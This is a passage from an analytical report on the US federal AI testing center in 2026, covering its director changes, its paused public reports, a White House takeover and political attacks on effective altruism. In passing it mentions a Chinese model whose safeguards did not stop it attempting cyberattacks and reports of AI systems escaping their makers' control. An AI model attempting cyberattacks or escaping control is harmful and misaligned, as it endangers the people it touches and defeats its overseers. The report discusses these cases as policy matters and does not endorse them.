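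In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain the changes. Khanna (2026) wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Axios and Collins had reported a resignation, though an official can resign under pressure. None of them connected Fall's exit to a past employer or to effective altruism, so that exit is weak evidence about whether associations bar people from the job. It does show that a candidate without Burns's ties could also leave quickly.

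NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the center's acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in at NIST only on 30 June. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the center still did not have one.

### The pause in reports and the move towards the White House

The center had meanwhile become much less open. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. In June administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based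 on unnamed sources.

Trump had signed that order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described the order as asking companies to submit new models for voluntary review. Secrecy about hacking is a plausible reason for the pause that is unrelated to who worked at the center.

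Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains his letter of 30 June to White House officials Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd asked them to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. He praised its "informed experts" and their work exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In 2024, Senate Republicans had used the background of one of those experts against the institute.

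Despite the pause, in July the center and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing results on how much Chinese models repeat propaganda or censor their answers, although Trump's own AI plan required it to study this and publish evaluations as appropriate.

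Whatever the reason, the pause made it harder for outsiders to check whether the center's tests were biased. For example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June and lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell reported in July that Anthropic had said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account of a favourable test is a poor substitute for a report by the researchers themselves.

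In October the White House planned to take closer control of the center by bringing in three of its senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. That was roughly when Burns lost his job, and the Burns affair may have been one of the coordination problems, though the official did not say so.

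The Information did not name the three officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had ties to effective altruism or to an AI company. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News published, that by November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more attention and money.

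Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. NIST scientists reportedly wanted something similar in 2024, when they worried about the influence of effective altruism. In 2026 the concern was the influence of the president's staff, who have far more power over the center than any donor.

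### The September attacks on effective altruism

A public argument about effective altruism began in September, after a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. Neither Burns's removal nor the changes at the center had started one. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that his post went viral and that the heads of leading AI companies then called for slower development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were among those giving warnings.

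Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". His officials and allies attacked effective altruism by name at about the same time:

- The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.
- Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian".
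- David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, counted organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

Sacks had left day-to-day work on AI policy in the White House earlier in the year to join the president's council of science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). His opinion could still matter, because Trump later commissioned a report on AI's risks from that council.

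Forlini also quotes Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Hegseth was presumably thinking of Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use. If so, he was treating the company and the movement as one, which makes it more plausible that other officials did the same when they learned about Burns. But Hegseth ran the Pentagon, and there is no report that he helped choose the center's director.

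Effective altruism was an easy political target. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of its members leaned left, and most were young, white and male. She argues that opponents of regulation attacked the movement to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to new laws. Her claim is persuasive because the warnings that started the argument also came from company chiefs, and Trump and his officials could not easily dismiss Altman as a fringe philosopher. The attacks did not obviously work, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

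Neither Forlini nor Scribner reports that anyone made these attacks on the center. By then Trump's appointees controlled it, and it was no longer regularly publishing reports that might annoy them. Critics who called the center's staff doomers would also have had to explain why the administration had kept the office for 20 months.

Christiano would have been the natural link. His seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board became public the day Coxon resigned (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). The same day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term and wrote that the AI industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He was a government adviser, and five days later the president called that risk a hoax. Even so, the reported attacks did not mention him or his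 government job.

The administration's policy was also less dismissive of AI safety than its slogans. That same month, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The center also had a role in the government's plans to test models before release. If the White House had thought effective altruists were running the center, it is unlikely to have planned to bring three of the center's senior officials into the White House a month later, unless it mainly wanted to monitor them.

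### Whom the center can hire

Many people who know how to test advanced models, including Burns and Christiano, learned to do it at OpenAI or Anthropic, or at nonprofits with links to EA funding, such as METR. Barring anyone with one of these backgrounds would exclude much of the field.

The case for excluding recent company employees is strongest for the director. The center tests models from only a handful of companies, so a director who had to stay out of everything involving Anthropic would miss a large part of the job. Deputies could make those decisions, but they would know that their boss had friends at the company, and perhaps shares in it. Other companies also give the center early access to their models voluntarily, and might hesitate to show them to someone who had just left a competitor.

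People can also move from government to AI companies. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting from government and academia to influence regulation. An official who hopes to join a company later may be as lenient towards it as one who used to work there, and a ban on former employees would not prevent that.

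Excluding people because an EA donor once funded their employer is harder to justify, since they usually have no financial interest in test results. A team drawn from the same few nonprofits may share assumptions about what is dangerous and overlook the same mistakes. That is a good reason to hire people with different views, including sceptics, but a ban would replace one narrow group with another.

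Supporters of hiring such people with safeguards argue that the government has little chance of checking companies' claims without staff who understand the technology as well as the companies do. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of Christiano's appointment, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said one of the best ways to manage AI was to bring in experts "from civil society to tech innovators". Jim Secreto, a former aide to Raimondo, argued in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that even an administration that wanted a different policy would do best to keep and expand the institute's technical staff.

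Some evidence suggests that this expertise helped the institute survive. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) listed the staff's technical skill among the reasons the office had so far escaped cuts, along with pushback from Congress and support from the technology industry. Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting effort while his company xAI signed an agreement to work with the institute. The agreement went ahead even though it posed a much more direct conflict between public and private interests than a researcher's former job.

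The recusals that the OpenAI Foundation announced for Christiano address the obvious objection to his sitting on its board, but they also mean the center can no longer use him to evaluate models, the work he knows best. With a recent employee who has no continuing role at a company, the center could require a narrower recusal and the sale of any shares, and would lose much less of that person's expertise.

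The center could also hire its director from outside the industry and its technical staff from inside it, which is roughly the arrangement it had under Fall. Britain's institute made a partly similar choice in September 2025, when it appointed as interim director a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies, national laboratories and universities can supply people who understand hacking or biological weapons. They have fewer people who have studied how an AI system might escape human control, so the center would probably still need researchers from the companies and nonprofits for that work.

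There is little evidence about recruitment itself. According to Lawfare, the White House reported that it had hired 250 AI practitioners across the government by October 2024, so federal agencies could attract such people then. ABC News reported departures from the center in 2026 but did not say how many people had left or why. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the center, and suggested that a permanent legal basis would help the center attract talent. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a critic of EA money might discount Transformer's opinion, but anyone can check the staff numbers.

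No one has shown that Burns's removal put other candidates off. The director's job stayed empty for at least three and a half months after Fall left, possibly because good candidates refused it, or because the White House was taking over the center's management and was in no hurry to fill the post. A researcher thinking of leaving an AI company for the government would still have reason to be wary, because it was hard to predict which past employer would be unacceptable. In 2024 Cruz had complained about Christiano's former job at OpenAI, and in 2026 the reported problem was Anthropic.
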